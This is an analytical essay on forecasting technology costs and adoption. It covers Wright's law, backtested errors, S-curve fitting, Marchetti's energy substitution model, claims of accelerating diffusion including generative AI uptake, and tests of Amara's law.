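Farmer and Lafond found that the squared errors in their backtests were about twice as large as this formula implies. They attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another such year. Runs of good or bad years carry the cost further from the forecast than independent shocks would. Some of the autocorrelation may come from how the data are recorded, since many of the figures are annual averages, and averaging a random walk produces the same pattern.

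The correction carries 63% of each year's shock over into the next year. In the worked example, this raises the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.59, which corresponds to an error of a factor of 1.8 in either direction. The forecaster also has to estimate K from only ten changes, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.67, or a factor of nearly 2. The one-standard-deviation range around $37 then runs from $19 to $72. The simple formula gives a good first guess but understates the uncertainty.

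The 63% figure needs some caution, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors they were trying to explain. When they estimated the carry-over from the cost records, the average was about 25%, which a statistical test rejected as too low to account for the errors. The match is still informative, because a single number had to fit the errors at twenty different horizons, and possibly no number would have. Lafond and his co-authors later used 23% for a solar forecast based on Moore's law, which gives a range about an eighth narrower than 63% would.

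With the correction in place, Farmer and Lafond could compare forecast errors for all their technologies on one scale. Raw errors differ widely between technologies: with five past changes and a ten-year horizon, the simple formula gives a typical error of a factor of 8 for memory chips and 1.3 for beer. But if each error is divided by its technology's K and by the square root of (τ + τ²/m), suitably corrected, the results should follow one bell-shaped curve, the Student t distribution, for every technology and horizon. The rescaled errors did fall close to that curve. In simulations of the model, between 16% and 21% of artificial datasets lay further from the curve than the real data did, depending on the measure of distance.

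Polystyrene records can therefore help someone forecast solar panels. They are evidence of how often forecasts of this kind miss, and by how much, but not of how fast solar will improve.

More than about eleven years ahead, real progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this well. Forecasts became more accurate as the researchers used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window they report in detail. This does not contradict the slowdowns that long averages hid in computing hardware, because those averages covered much more than 16 years, and forecasts can improve on average across many technologies even if the trend in one of them breaks seriously.

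The model also implies when extrapolating the trend is more accurate than forecasting no change. A "no change" forecast ignores the drift, so its expected squared error is μ²τ² + K²τ. This is larger than the variance above only if m is larger than (K/μ)², and the condition is the same at every horizon. The table applies this rule to figures from Lafond and his co-authors.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Yearly noise (K) | Past changes needed to beat "no change" |
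|---|---|---|---|
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 1 |
| Solar modules | 11% | 0.15 | 2 |
| Beer (Japan) | 4% | 0.04 | 2 |
| Primary magnesium | 3% | 0.09 | 9 |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | 14 |

Autocorrelation nearly doubles these numbers. Someone with five years of aluminium prices would therefore have made better forecasts by assuming no change, even though aluminium got cheaper over the whole record.

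### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies for lack of clear improvement, and the share removed varied by industry. They removed only four of the 43 records they class as chemicals, a group that includes metals, but six of the ten energy records: nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, gas-fired power and Brazilian ethanol. The four energy records they kept were solar modules, concentrating solar power, wind turbines and geothermal electricity. A few of the six removed may have been improving despite the noise in their records, since ethanol got cheaper by about 5% a year, but very erratically.

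Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies that remained, and many of their records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The evidence therefore comes largely from the chemical industry of the mid-twentieth century, when demand was growing quickly. Lafond and his co-authors also warn that their records come from published studies of experience curves, which tend to cover products that got cheaper.

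McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, split the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into its parts. The price of coal at the mine fluctuated with no trend and was statistically indistinguishable from a random walk without drift. They suggest that this is because coal is a commodity. If its price were expected to fall steadily, traders would bet on the fall and so remove the pattern. The cost of a manufactured product depends more on accumulated knowledge of how to design and make it, so trading can't remove a downward trend in the same way.

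Coal-fired power plants improved for decades, as technologies typically do. Their average efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity, rose from below 3% to about a third before levelling off around 1960. Construction costs fell by a factor of 5.4 up to 1970, then rose until 1990, partly because new plants had to control their pollution. A forecaster in 1969 who extrapolated the previous sixty-odd years of construction costs would have wrongly predicted further declines.

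Coal-fired electricity shows two ways a cost trend can end. First, a cheap ingredient can come to dominate the cost. Once plants had stopped becoming more efficient, the price of coal limited how far the price of electricity could fall, and better engineering could do little about it. McNerney and his co-authors calculate that raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut the fuel cost by only 23%. Second, the product can change. A plant with pollution controls does a different job from one without them. Similarly, the price of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law closely for as long as Ford made it, but its successors were better cars and cost more.

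The cost of nuclear power in the United States rose by a factor of two or three over the decades after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. A steady rise is consistent with the generalised Moore's law if the law is only that costs change at a steady rate. But people usually take it to mean that technologies get cheaper, which is true of many technologies, though nuclear power and coal are clear exceptions.

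### Whether production causes the fall

Governments often use Wright's law to justify subsidies, on the reasoning that if making more solar panels lowers their cost, paying for more now will make them cheap sooner. The backtests don't show whether production lowers cost, because a law can forecast well without describing a cause. Low prices also attract buyers, so falling costs could be raising production instead.

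The economist William Nordhaus built a small model that shows how misleading the correlation between cost and cumulative production can be. In the model, experience has no effect on cost, which falls 5% a year for outside reasons, such as progress in other industries. Demand would grow 10% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales, so production grows by about 15% a year. Someone who plots cost against cumulative production will find an exponent of −5/15, or −0.33, and wrongly conclude that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, the classic figure for a learning curve.

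The usual remedy is to estimate the effects of time and experience jointly. But when production grows exponentially, the two rise together, so researchers cannot separate their effects statistically. They need a case in which production rose for reasons unrelated to price and then stopped growing.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American arms production during the Second World War as a natural experiment. Battlefield needs largely determined demand. Military output also surged and then levelled off or fell, so time and cumulative production no longer moved together. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the spring of 1944, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling.

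They assembled three data sets. The first covered the labour needed for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 previously unpublished series from Ford's archives. The second gave the cost of 523 military products near the beginning and near the end of the war. The third contained ten price indices for contracts with branches of the War Department.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of production, ignoring time | The same, allowing for a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
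|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost (523 products) | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices (10 indices) | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The first two columns of percentages are calculated from the estimated exponents. Allowing for time lowers the effect of experience in every dataset but does not remove it. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concluded that experience and outside progress mattered roughly equally. On that estimate, a subsidy would lower costs, but more slowly than a naive reading of Wright's law suggests.

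The evidence for an effect of experience is strongest in the labour data, which have the most observations. It is weaker in the contract prices, where the effect disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend. They had also left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods, because its prices had risen. A weakness of the labour data is that factories were installing a great deal of machinery, which cuts hours per unit by more than it cuts total cost. An earlier study of Liberty ships, which were mass-produced American cargo vessels, had concluded that machinery explained much of what looked like learning. A study of a Boeing bomber plant found that productivity stopped rising when output fell, unlike with the armoured car.

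Wartime factories also made large numbers of nearly fixed designs, whereas solar panels in 2020 were a different product from those in 1980. Some technologies improve before anyone sells them. Lafond et al. (2017) cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found substantial improvement in technologies with little or no production, where manufacturing experience could not have been the cause.

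Either law will do for forecasting next decade's price if production keeps growing as before, whatever the cause of the price trend. The cause matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the price.

### Solar and battery prices since the forecasts

Forecasts of years that have not yet happened are a stricter test than backtests, which use data the researchers already had. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time, so the 2030 range extended from far below that cost to about double it.

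Farmer and Lafond forecast only the price of the modules, starting from $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They used all 33 yearly changes in their record, with a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2024, their formula gives a central forecast of about $0.27 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.06 to $1.25. By the end of 2024, modules were selling on the world market for roughly $0.10 a watt, or $0.07 to $0.08 in 2013 dollars.

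The price was therefore within the range but near the bottom. It had fallen by about 20% a year, twice the forecast rate. The trend forecast was too high by a factor of more than three, while a forecast of no change would have been too high by a factor of about eleven. The low price partly reflected a glut, with many manufacturers selling at a loss, so the fall in price may overstate how far the cost of making modules had fallen.

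The average price of lithium-ion battery packs, which were not in Farmer and Lafond's data, fell from about $800 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2013 to about $115 in 2024 after inflation, or roughly 16% a year. This fits the generalised Moore's law, but it is weaker evidence than the solar forecast. People cite batteries because they became cheap, and a fair test would also include the storage technologies that did not.

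## S-curves of adoption and the claim that adoption is speeding up

The cost of a technology can fall by the same percentage every year for a century, but adoption slows once most potential users have adopted, as when nearly every household has a telephone. Adoption therefore tends to follow an S-curve, and Tsai and colleagues found that growth curves are still among the most popular tools for extrapolating technology trends. A growth curve's accuracy as a forecast depends mostly on its ceiling, which is the hardest part to estimate early. A separate folk law holds that each new technology spreads faster than the one before, so the curves are getting steeper.

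### The curves and their parameters

Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838 to describe population growth:

Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Y is adoption in year t, L is the ceiling, and t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The parameter k is the growth rate when almost nobody has the technology. As adoption rises, the growth rate falls to k × (1 − Y/L), so it is proportional to the share of the ceiling not yet reached. With k at 0.3, adoption grows by about 35% a year at first and about 16% a year at the halfway point.

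J.C. Fisher and R.H. Pry applied the same curve in 1970 to one product replacing another. If f is the new product's share of the market, then

f / (1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

The left side is the ratio of new to old. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, so a forecaster can plot it and extend it with a ruler. At k = 0.3, the ratio takes about 15 years to go from 1:9 to 9:1. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) explains that Fisher and Pry assumed a product with a few percent of the market would go on to take all of it. Fixing the ceiling at 100% leaves only two parameters to estimate.

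Frank Bass separated two reasons for adopting in his 1969 model:

new adopters per year = (p + q × Y/L) × (L − Y)

Here p is the chance that someone without the technology adopts it in a given year regardless of what others do, and q measures how much other people's adoption adds to that chance. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.4 in a market of 1,000 households, 30 buy in the first year. Once 500 own the product, each of the other 500 has a 23% chance of buying it within a year (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.5), so about 115 do.

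The Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists first used for the growth of animals, adds a shape parameter β to the logistic, making the growth rate k × (1 − (Y/L)^β). If β is 1, the curve is the logistic. If β is 2/3, growth slows sooner. The growth rate is 78% of k at a tenth of the ceiling, compared with 90% for the logistic, and adoption is fastest at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%. The Gompertz curve is the limiting case as β approaches zero. Its growth rate falls from the start, and adoption is fastest at 37% of the ceiling.

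### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose a technology has a million users today. One forecaster expects it to level off at 20 million and another at 200 million. Both use a logistic curve with k = 0.3.

| Year | Users if the ceiling is 20 million | Users if the ceiling is 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ago | 52,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 years ago | 232,000 | 224,000 |
| Today | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
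| In 10 years | 10.3 million | 18.3 million |
| In 20 years | 19.1 million | 134 million |
| In 30 years | 20.0 million | 195 million |

Suppose two forecasters fit logistic curves to the same adoption record, one assuming that adoption has reached 5% of its ceiling and the other 0.5%. Their curves never differ by more than about 5% over the past ten years, and adoption records are rarely that precise. Both forecasters can estimate the growth rate well from past data, but the ceiling affects the curve only through the factor (1 − Y/L), where Y is adoption and L is the ceiling. Today that factor is 0.95 for one and 0.995 for the other. Thirty years from now, their forecasts differ almost tenfold.

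This suggests that early estimates of the ceiling should be scattered. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), shows that they also tend to be too low. He generated 10,000 artificial histories from a logistic curve with a known ceiling and a little added noise, then fitted each one using only its early years. With the first 5% of the curve, the standard fit to the Fisher-Pry line gave a median ceiling of 40% of the true one, and half the estimates lay between 20% and 55%. Fitting the curve directly to the adoption figures, the more common method, gave a better median of 70%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times as much. The underestimate persisted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. The estimates of k were close to right at every stage when the method suited the noise.

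A fit with too low a ceiling still looks good because the fitting procedure compensates by placing the midpoint too early. With 5% of the curve visible, the true midpoint was ten years away, but the typical fit put it seven years away. The resulting forecast followed the true curve until adoption reached about 20% of the ceiling, then fell increasingly behind. Wagenvoort offers this as a partly statistical explanation of Amara's law.

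He also proposes a correction. The forecaster uses the estimated growth rate and noise to simulate many new histories, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and scales up the original estimate to match. In his simulations, this raised the median estimate from 40% of the true ceiling to about 100%, with the middle half of estimates between 60% and 125%. But the forecaster has to know what kind of noise the data contain, and the correction gets worse as the noise grows. The main simulations used a noise level of 0.1, while the level was about 0.5 in the solar data and 0.4 in the electric car data, which had only 15 yearly observations. His corrected forecasts for 2030 are about 9,000 gigawatts of solar capacity, nearly five times the 2024 level, and electric cars making up about 70% of new car sales. Both are best read as illustrations of the method, which is how he presents them.

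### One hundred and twenty completed curves

For another chapter of the thesis, Wagenvoort worked with Joel Dyer, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer to test whether data on past technologies could make up for the limits of early data on a new one. If most technologies follow a similar path, a forecaster can use the shape of that path instead of estimating it from a few points.

They collected 1,362 series covering 339 technologies and kept 120, from twelfth-century monasteries to mobile phones. Each series needed at least ten observations, including five from before it reached 35% of its estimated ceiling, and had to have passed 80% of that ceiling. They then removed duplicates and 34 more technologies, among them satellite launches, high-speed rail and carbon capture, mostly because the data were erratic or showed no sign of levelling off. Some filter like this is unavoidable, because a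 forecast of a ceiling can only be checked against a known ceiling. But it means that every technology in the test had already completed an S-curve, as they acknowledge. Their results show how well one can forecast a technology early on if it will follow an S-curve, but give little indication of how many technologies do.

Rescaled to the same height, speed and midpoint, the 120 histories fall close to a single path, and the Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β at 2/3 explains 93% of the variation. The evidence for that value of β is weaker. Fitted one at a time, the technologies had a median β of 1.28, and just over half of them grew fastest after the halfway point, whereas a β of 2/3 implies the fastest growth comes before it. In simulations, such estimates tended to come out too high, but another test, which compared growth rates at each stage, supported a β of about 0.35. The value of 2/3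 is a compromise. The good fit can't establish that it is correct, because the logistic and Gompertz curves also explain more than 90% of the variation in a typical technology.

The curves differ more in how well they forecast. For each technology, the test fitted the curves to the data up to the point when adoption reached 5% of its eventual ceiling, then compared the forecasts with later adoption. Only 68 technologies had enough early data. The table converts the median errors into factors, so 2 means a typical forecast was half or double the true figure. The last row shows the error from assuming that adoption would stay at 5%.

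| Curve | When adoption reached 10% of the ceiling | 25% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanffy-Richards (β = 2/3) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Gompertz | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| No change | 2 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 20 |

All three curves beat a forecast of "no change" by a wide margin, and the Bertalanffy-Richards curve did best from the halfway point on. Its typical error was within a factor of 2.7, not the factor of two that the paper reports, because the paper treats a logarithmic error of 1 as an error of 100%. Still, a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.7 several decades ahead is useful when 95% of the growth was still to come at the time it was made.

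The ranking changes for forecasts made later, at 10%, 25% or 50% of the ceiling, where the Gompertz curve had the smallest average error. From 25%, its typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, against 1.75 for Bertalanffy-Richards. The paper still favours Bertalanffy-Richards, because Gompertz forecasts run low (typically about half the true figure when made at 5%) and their ranges are badly overconfident. That is a good reason for anyone who needs probabilities, but Gompertz would have given a better single-number forecast for a technology at 25% of its ceiling. The Bass model did much worse than the others, though its settings had not been tuned and the paper draws no strong conclusion from this.

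The method also produces probabilities, so its calibration can be checked. The ranges were too narrow at first, and adoption exceeded the upper end too often. The largest gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies averaged 23 percentage points. Stretching the ranges, more at the top than at the bottom, cut the gap to 13 points. The amount of stretching was estimated from the same 120 technologies, but leaving out each technology in turn barely changed the result.

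A related test gave the model each technology's true ceiling and its adoption data up to 10% of that ceiling, then had it predict when adoption would reach half the ceiling. The 90% prediction ranges contained the actual year 45% of the time before stretching and 76% after. In this test, stretching made the ranges far better, but they were still somewhat too narrow.

### Solar, wind and nuclear power

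Solar and wind are not among the 120, so Wagenvoort and his co-authors could treat them as new cases. They measured useful energy, which is the energy left after losses in delivery and use. Solar supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours in 2024, and their median forecast for 2050 is about 80, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. Wind supplied just over 2, and the median forecast is about 5, with a range of 4 to 17.

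The ranges differ in width because the model can estimate wind's ceiling more precisely than solar's. Wind's growth has begun to slow, and the model puts it at 12% to 63% of its ceiling. Solar's growth is still almost exponential, so the model can place it only between 0.3% and 14%. The top of the solar range for 2050 is 36 times the bottom. Much of that width comes from the stretching. Before the stretching, a version of the forecast based on installed solar capacity ran from about 25 to 219, about a ninefold range.

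The median forecast for solar is roughly equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The model doesn't account for demand, prices or competition from other sources, so it can produce a forecast of 470 petawatt-hours, about six times current consumption. The low end of the range may be more informative, because it is still above the 7.7 petawatt-hours that solar supplies in the typical scenario for 2050 in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

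Backtests on energy technologies show how the method fails. Using data up to 1974, it forecast about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful nuclear energy for 2024. The real figure was about 2,500, in the lower tail of the forecast's 95% range. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the regulation that followed, came after the data ended. For gas and hydropower, the forecasts were too low because they were based on a fixed ceiling, while the total energy market kept growing by about 2% a year. In a solar forecast from 2010, the real figures stayed just inside the upper edge of the range until 2024.

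### Marchetti's energy forecasts

Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, proposed in *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975) treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as products competing for one market. With his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic, he extended the Fisher-Pry model to more than two competitors. In their model, each energy source's share rises along one S-shaped (logistic) curve and later falls along another. At any time, one source is passing from growth to decline, and it gets whatever share the others leave over.

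Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted the model to about 300 cases, and the fits were consistently good. Marchetti also reported that equations fitted to part of the record matched data outside it, and concluded that it might be possible to forecast 50 years ahead to within a few percent. Each source's share of world energy had changed smoothly for over a century despite many political changes, so they doubted that politics mattered much. They also did not expect the oil price rises after 1973 to alter how fast the shares changed. They forecast that coal would fade fairly quickly, that natural gas would become very important, and that solar, geothermal and fusion power would stay negligible for 50 years.

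Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared the model's shares with the real ones for the end of the twentieth century.

| Source | Forecast share of world energy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 52% | About 25% |
| Oil | 25% | About 37% |
| Coal | 10% | About 25% |

Devezas and colleagues found that shares hardly moved after the mid-1980s, so a forecaster who had assumed then that they would stay constant would have done much better. Marchetti noticed that coal and gas had stopped following their curves around 1975, and he attributed this to laws that forbade burning natural gas in power plants. Elsewhere he wrote that departures from the curves had never exceeded a few percent in a century and were "always reabsorbed elastically", but by 2000 the departure for gas was 27 percentage points.

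The model failed because it could not represent a halt in substitution. Under the Fisher-Pry assumption, an energy source that is gaining share keeps gaining at the same rate until a newer source pushes it into decline, so the model had to forecast that gas's share would keep rising. The backtest could not reveal this flaw because it covered only decades of steady substitution.

Some of the other forecasts did better. The cautious guess for nuclear power was 6% of world energy in 2000, and Wagenvoort puts its plateau at about 4.5% of useful energy, a slightly different measure. Solar was negligible for most of the 50 years, as forecast, with 0.04% of useful energy in 2010, but it had reached 2.4% by 2024. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected a new source to take about a century to go from 1% to half of the world market. The Oxford median forecast for solar, which also uses S-curves, implies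 a far shorter time, and the next decade should show which is closer.

Later forecasts from the same model have also been unstable. In *Forecasting energy needs with logistics*, Modis (2019) used data since 1965 and expected renewables to grow only at the expense of nuclear power, with coal, oil and gas still the main sources in 2050. Modis (2024) expected renewables to reach around 30% by mid-century, about as much as natural gas, and as much as coal and oil combined.

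### Whether each technology spreads faster than the last

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known version of this claim in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Individual technologies follow S-curves, but a new one takes over as the old one flattens. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling about every decade. Much of his evidence concerns computing costs, but he also charted how many years inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population. The telephone took 35 years and the World Wide Web took seven.

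That is a fivefold drop over the 115 years between the two starting dates, so the time halved about every 50 years. Kurzweil said that the doubling every decade described the present rate. The last two entries on his chart, the mobile phone and the Web, are roughly consistent with it, but two entries are weak evidence of a trend.

The chart also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Kurzweil counted from 1897 for radio and 1926 for television, when inventors were still demonstrating equipment. For the mobile phone he used 1983, when the first American network opened, although an engineer had made a call on a handheld phone in 1973. The last column below counts from when the public could first buy each product or service.

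| Technology | Kurzweil's starting year | Years to a quarter of Americans | Years from public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 33 (from 1878) |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 8 (from 1920) |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 11 (from 1941) |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 16 (from 1975) |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 13 (from 1983) |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 | 7 (from 1991) |

The steady acceleration disappears when the same definition is used for every technology. The telephone was slow, perhaps because companies had to run a wire to every home, and the five later technologies took between 7 and 16 years, with no consistent trend. Television's 11 years include World War II, which stopped most production of sets.

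*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 45 years, but lags were shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than a decade for the internet. The study used far more data than Kurzweil's chart and is much better evidence of acceleration. But its data ended in 2003, so among countries that had a technology by then, the longest measurable lag was 20 years for one invented in 1983 and two centuries for steamships.

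The same problem affects the Oxford data. Wagenvoort found that the early growth rate k was higher for technologies that appeared later, rising by about 1% a year, or doubling in about 70 years. He warns that his filter may have caused some of this rise, because it excludes technologies that haven't reached 80% of their ceiling, and slow recent ones won't have done so yet. By a rough calculation, going from 1% to 80% of the ceiling in 30 years on a logistic curve takes a k of about 0.2, which is roughly the median in his data. So if technologies that appeared in the early 1990s had speeds typical of his data, the filter would remove about half of them. One that appeared in 1900 could have qualified with a k of 0.05.

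Digital technologies may not spread unusually fast either. The median k was 0.34 for the ten information and communication technologies in the sample and 0.21 for the rest. On the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, those rates mean about 17 and 28 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. With only ten digital technologies, a gap that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) distinguishes when a country starts using a technology from how intensively it ends up using it. For example, a country with one power station has adopted electricity, but uses it much less intensively than a country where every home has electric heating. Over two centuries, the delay before poor countries started using new technologies moved closer to that of rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use widened. The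 claim that technologies are spreading faster is therefore well supported for first arrival, at least across countries, but the evidence on depth of use in poor countries points the other way.

### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, is the usual example of record speed. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found that 39% had used generative AI. They compared this with about 20% for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and about 20% for personal computers three years after IBM launched its model in 1981. A change in the survey later raised their 2024 figure to 45%, and the figure for August 2025 was 55%. The revision therefore added 6 percentage points, compared with 10 points from a year of growth.

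The starting dates matter less here than on Kurzweil's chart. Even counting from 2020, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers, generative AI spread faster than the Web. It reached 39% in four years, while the Web took about six years from 1991 to reach 20%. The choice of starting date matters much more for the internet as a whole. In 2000, 52% of American adults were online. Reaching that level took 31 years if the internet began with its military-funded predecessor in 1969, 17 if it began with the modern protocols in 1983, and nine if it began with the Web.

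The definition of a user changes the answer more. In the 2024 survey, about a quarter of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and only about one in ten used it every working day. Gallup found a similar pattern at the end of 2025, in figures published in January 2026. Among American employees, 46% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 26% at least a few times a week and 12% daily. Generative AI passed Kurzweil's threshold of a quarter of the population in under two years if trying it counts, but daily use at work had not reached that threshold after three years.

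Household surveys of television or the telephone counted people who had paid for a device and usually used it every day. Trying a free chatbot on a phone one already owns is a much smaller step. Generative AI runs on equipment that spread during earlier S-curves, so its quick start partly reflects how widely people had already adopted computers, smartphones and the internet.

In January 2026 Microsoft estimated, based on usage data from its products, that 28% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in the second half of 2025, about half the share in the survey by Bick and his colleagues. It estimated 25% for richer countries and 14% for poorer ones, a gap that had widened slightly since the first half of the year. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release, so the adoption lag was close to zero. The remaining gap is in how much people use the technology,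 as Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

S-curves that fit the same surveys can give different forecasts. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 45% in August 2024 and 55% a year later reaches 90% in 2030. One with a ceiling of 65% fits the same two points but has levelled off at 65% by 2030. The curve with the higher ceiling also implies that about a quarter of Americans were using generative AI in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Adoption started far more abruptly than a logistic curve allows. A Bass curve with a high p, which represents the many people who tried it without waiting for others, would describe the start better. Neither curve predicts whether the people who have tried it will come to use it every day.

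## Amara's law and the direction of forecasting errors

Wagenvoort's simulations showed that a curve fitted to a technology's early years usually underestimates the technology's ceiling, and he offered this as a partial explanation of Amara's law. The law is the broader claim that people expect too much of a technology at first and too little later. Comparing old, dated forecasts with what happened can, in principle, show whether people's errors run in those directions.

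### Where the saying comes from

The maxim that J.C.R. Licklider quoted in his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future* used one year for the short run and five or ten years for the long run. Futility Closet dates Roy Amara's version to 1978, when he was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Amara replaced the years with "the short run" and "the long run" and applied the saying to the effect of a technology. Bill Gates's version uses years again, two and ten. WIST, an online collection of quotations, traces his wording to the afterword of the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*.

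Amara had probably been saying it for a while. The forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked for him for more than a decade from 1984, thought the first instance was in some report from the 1960s or 1970s. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* gives Saffo's account in a footnote. According to Saffo, Amara thought the remark was obvious and was a bit uncomfortable that people had named it after him.

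The versions disagree about timing. Matt Ridley, a science writer, holds that people expect too much of an innovation for the first ten years. According to Licklider's maxim, they expect too little from year five onward. The two conflict at seven years, for example, though they may be about different things, since Licklider was writing about what people can get done and Ridley about what an invention does to the world. Amara's own version gives no dates, so it doesn't conflict with either. It also doesn't specify whose forecasts "we" refers to, and inventors, investors, journalists and government statisticians often disagree about the same technology in the same year.

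### A version that can fail

Amara's law can be tested as the claim that forecasts of a specific quantity are too high at short horizons and too low at long ones.

Suppose a technology's impact follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint in year 15 and a growth rate of 0.4. In year 0 a forecaster expects the impact to grow by 3 units a year.

| Year | Forecast | Actual impact | Average impact if four in ten such technologies survive |
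|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| 15 | 45 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 88 | 35 |
| 30 | 90 | 100 | 40 |

The forecast is too high at year 10 (30 against 12) and too low at year 20 (60 against 88), as Amara's law predicts. The two lines cross a little after year 14 and again around year 33, when the forecaster's straight line passes the ceiling. After that the forecast is too high again, so the long-run underestimate is not permanent.

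The result also depends on how optimistic the forecaster was. Anyone who expected more than 4.4 units a year would have been too high on every date, because actual impact never averages more than that per year from the start. A forecaster who expected 1 unit a year would have been too low from about year 9. So the law follows from the S-curve only if forecasters are optimistic by roughly the right amount.

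The last column of the table shows the bigger problem, which is that nobody knows in year 0 which technologies will succeed. If the forecaster expects 3 units a year from each of ten technologies and six of them fail, the average impact at year 20 is 35 against a forecast of 60. The forecast is too high at every horizon, so the law doesn't hold. At least 68% of the technologies would have to survive for the forecast to be too low on average at year 20. The survival rate of four in ten is made up for the example, but Funk's check on *Technology Review*'s breakthrough picks doesn't suggest that it is too low. Four of the forty picks had sales above $10 billion about a decade later.

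A defender of Amara's law could reply that a few technologies have most of the impact. Suppose ten technologies are each forecast to have an impact of 60. Nine have none, and the tenth is electricity, with an impact of 1,000. Nine of the ten forecasts were too high, yet the total impact of 1,000 exceeded the total forecast of 600. On this reading, people underestimate technology as a whole in the long run even though they overestimate most technologies. This is a reasonable position, and perhaps what some people mean by the law, but it is useless for judging a particular invention, which is what people usually quote the law for.

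To run the test, a researcher would choose a source of forecasts before looking at the outcomes, score each forecast at fixed horizons (say five and twenty years), and count a technology that died as having zero impact. With 100 independent forecasts and no bias, 60 or more would be too low only about 3% of the time. Independent forecasts are hard to find, though. A hundred forecasts of solar power share most of their errors, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

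### Why people might err this way

Shane Greenstein, an economist who writes a column for the magazine *IEEE Micro*, attributes each half of the law to a different cause. In the 2026 column on Digitopoly, he attributes the early overestimates to friction. Engineers design a product in a laboratory, where everyone has the same goal, but the customer is an organisation with a procurement process, old systems that the product must work with, staff who need training, and departments that want different things. One of his examples is VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but the coloured overlay convinced them because they could show it to a reluctant patient. The company could learn that only by meeting dentists, which takes time that early forecasts leave out.

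Greenstein attributes the late underestimates to accumulation. Once firms get past the friction, thousands of them experiment, copy what works and build new businesses on top of each other's. After recorded music went digital, streaming, subscriptions and social media together changed how people find and pay for it. No single person knew enough to foresee that combination.

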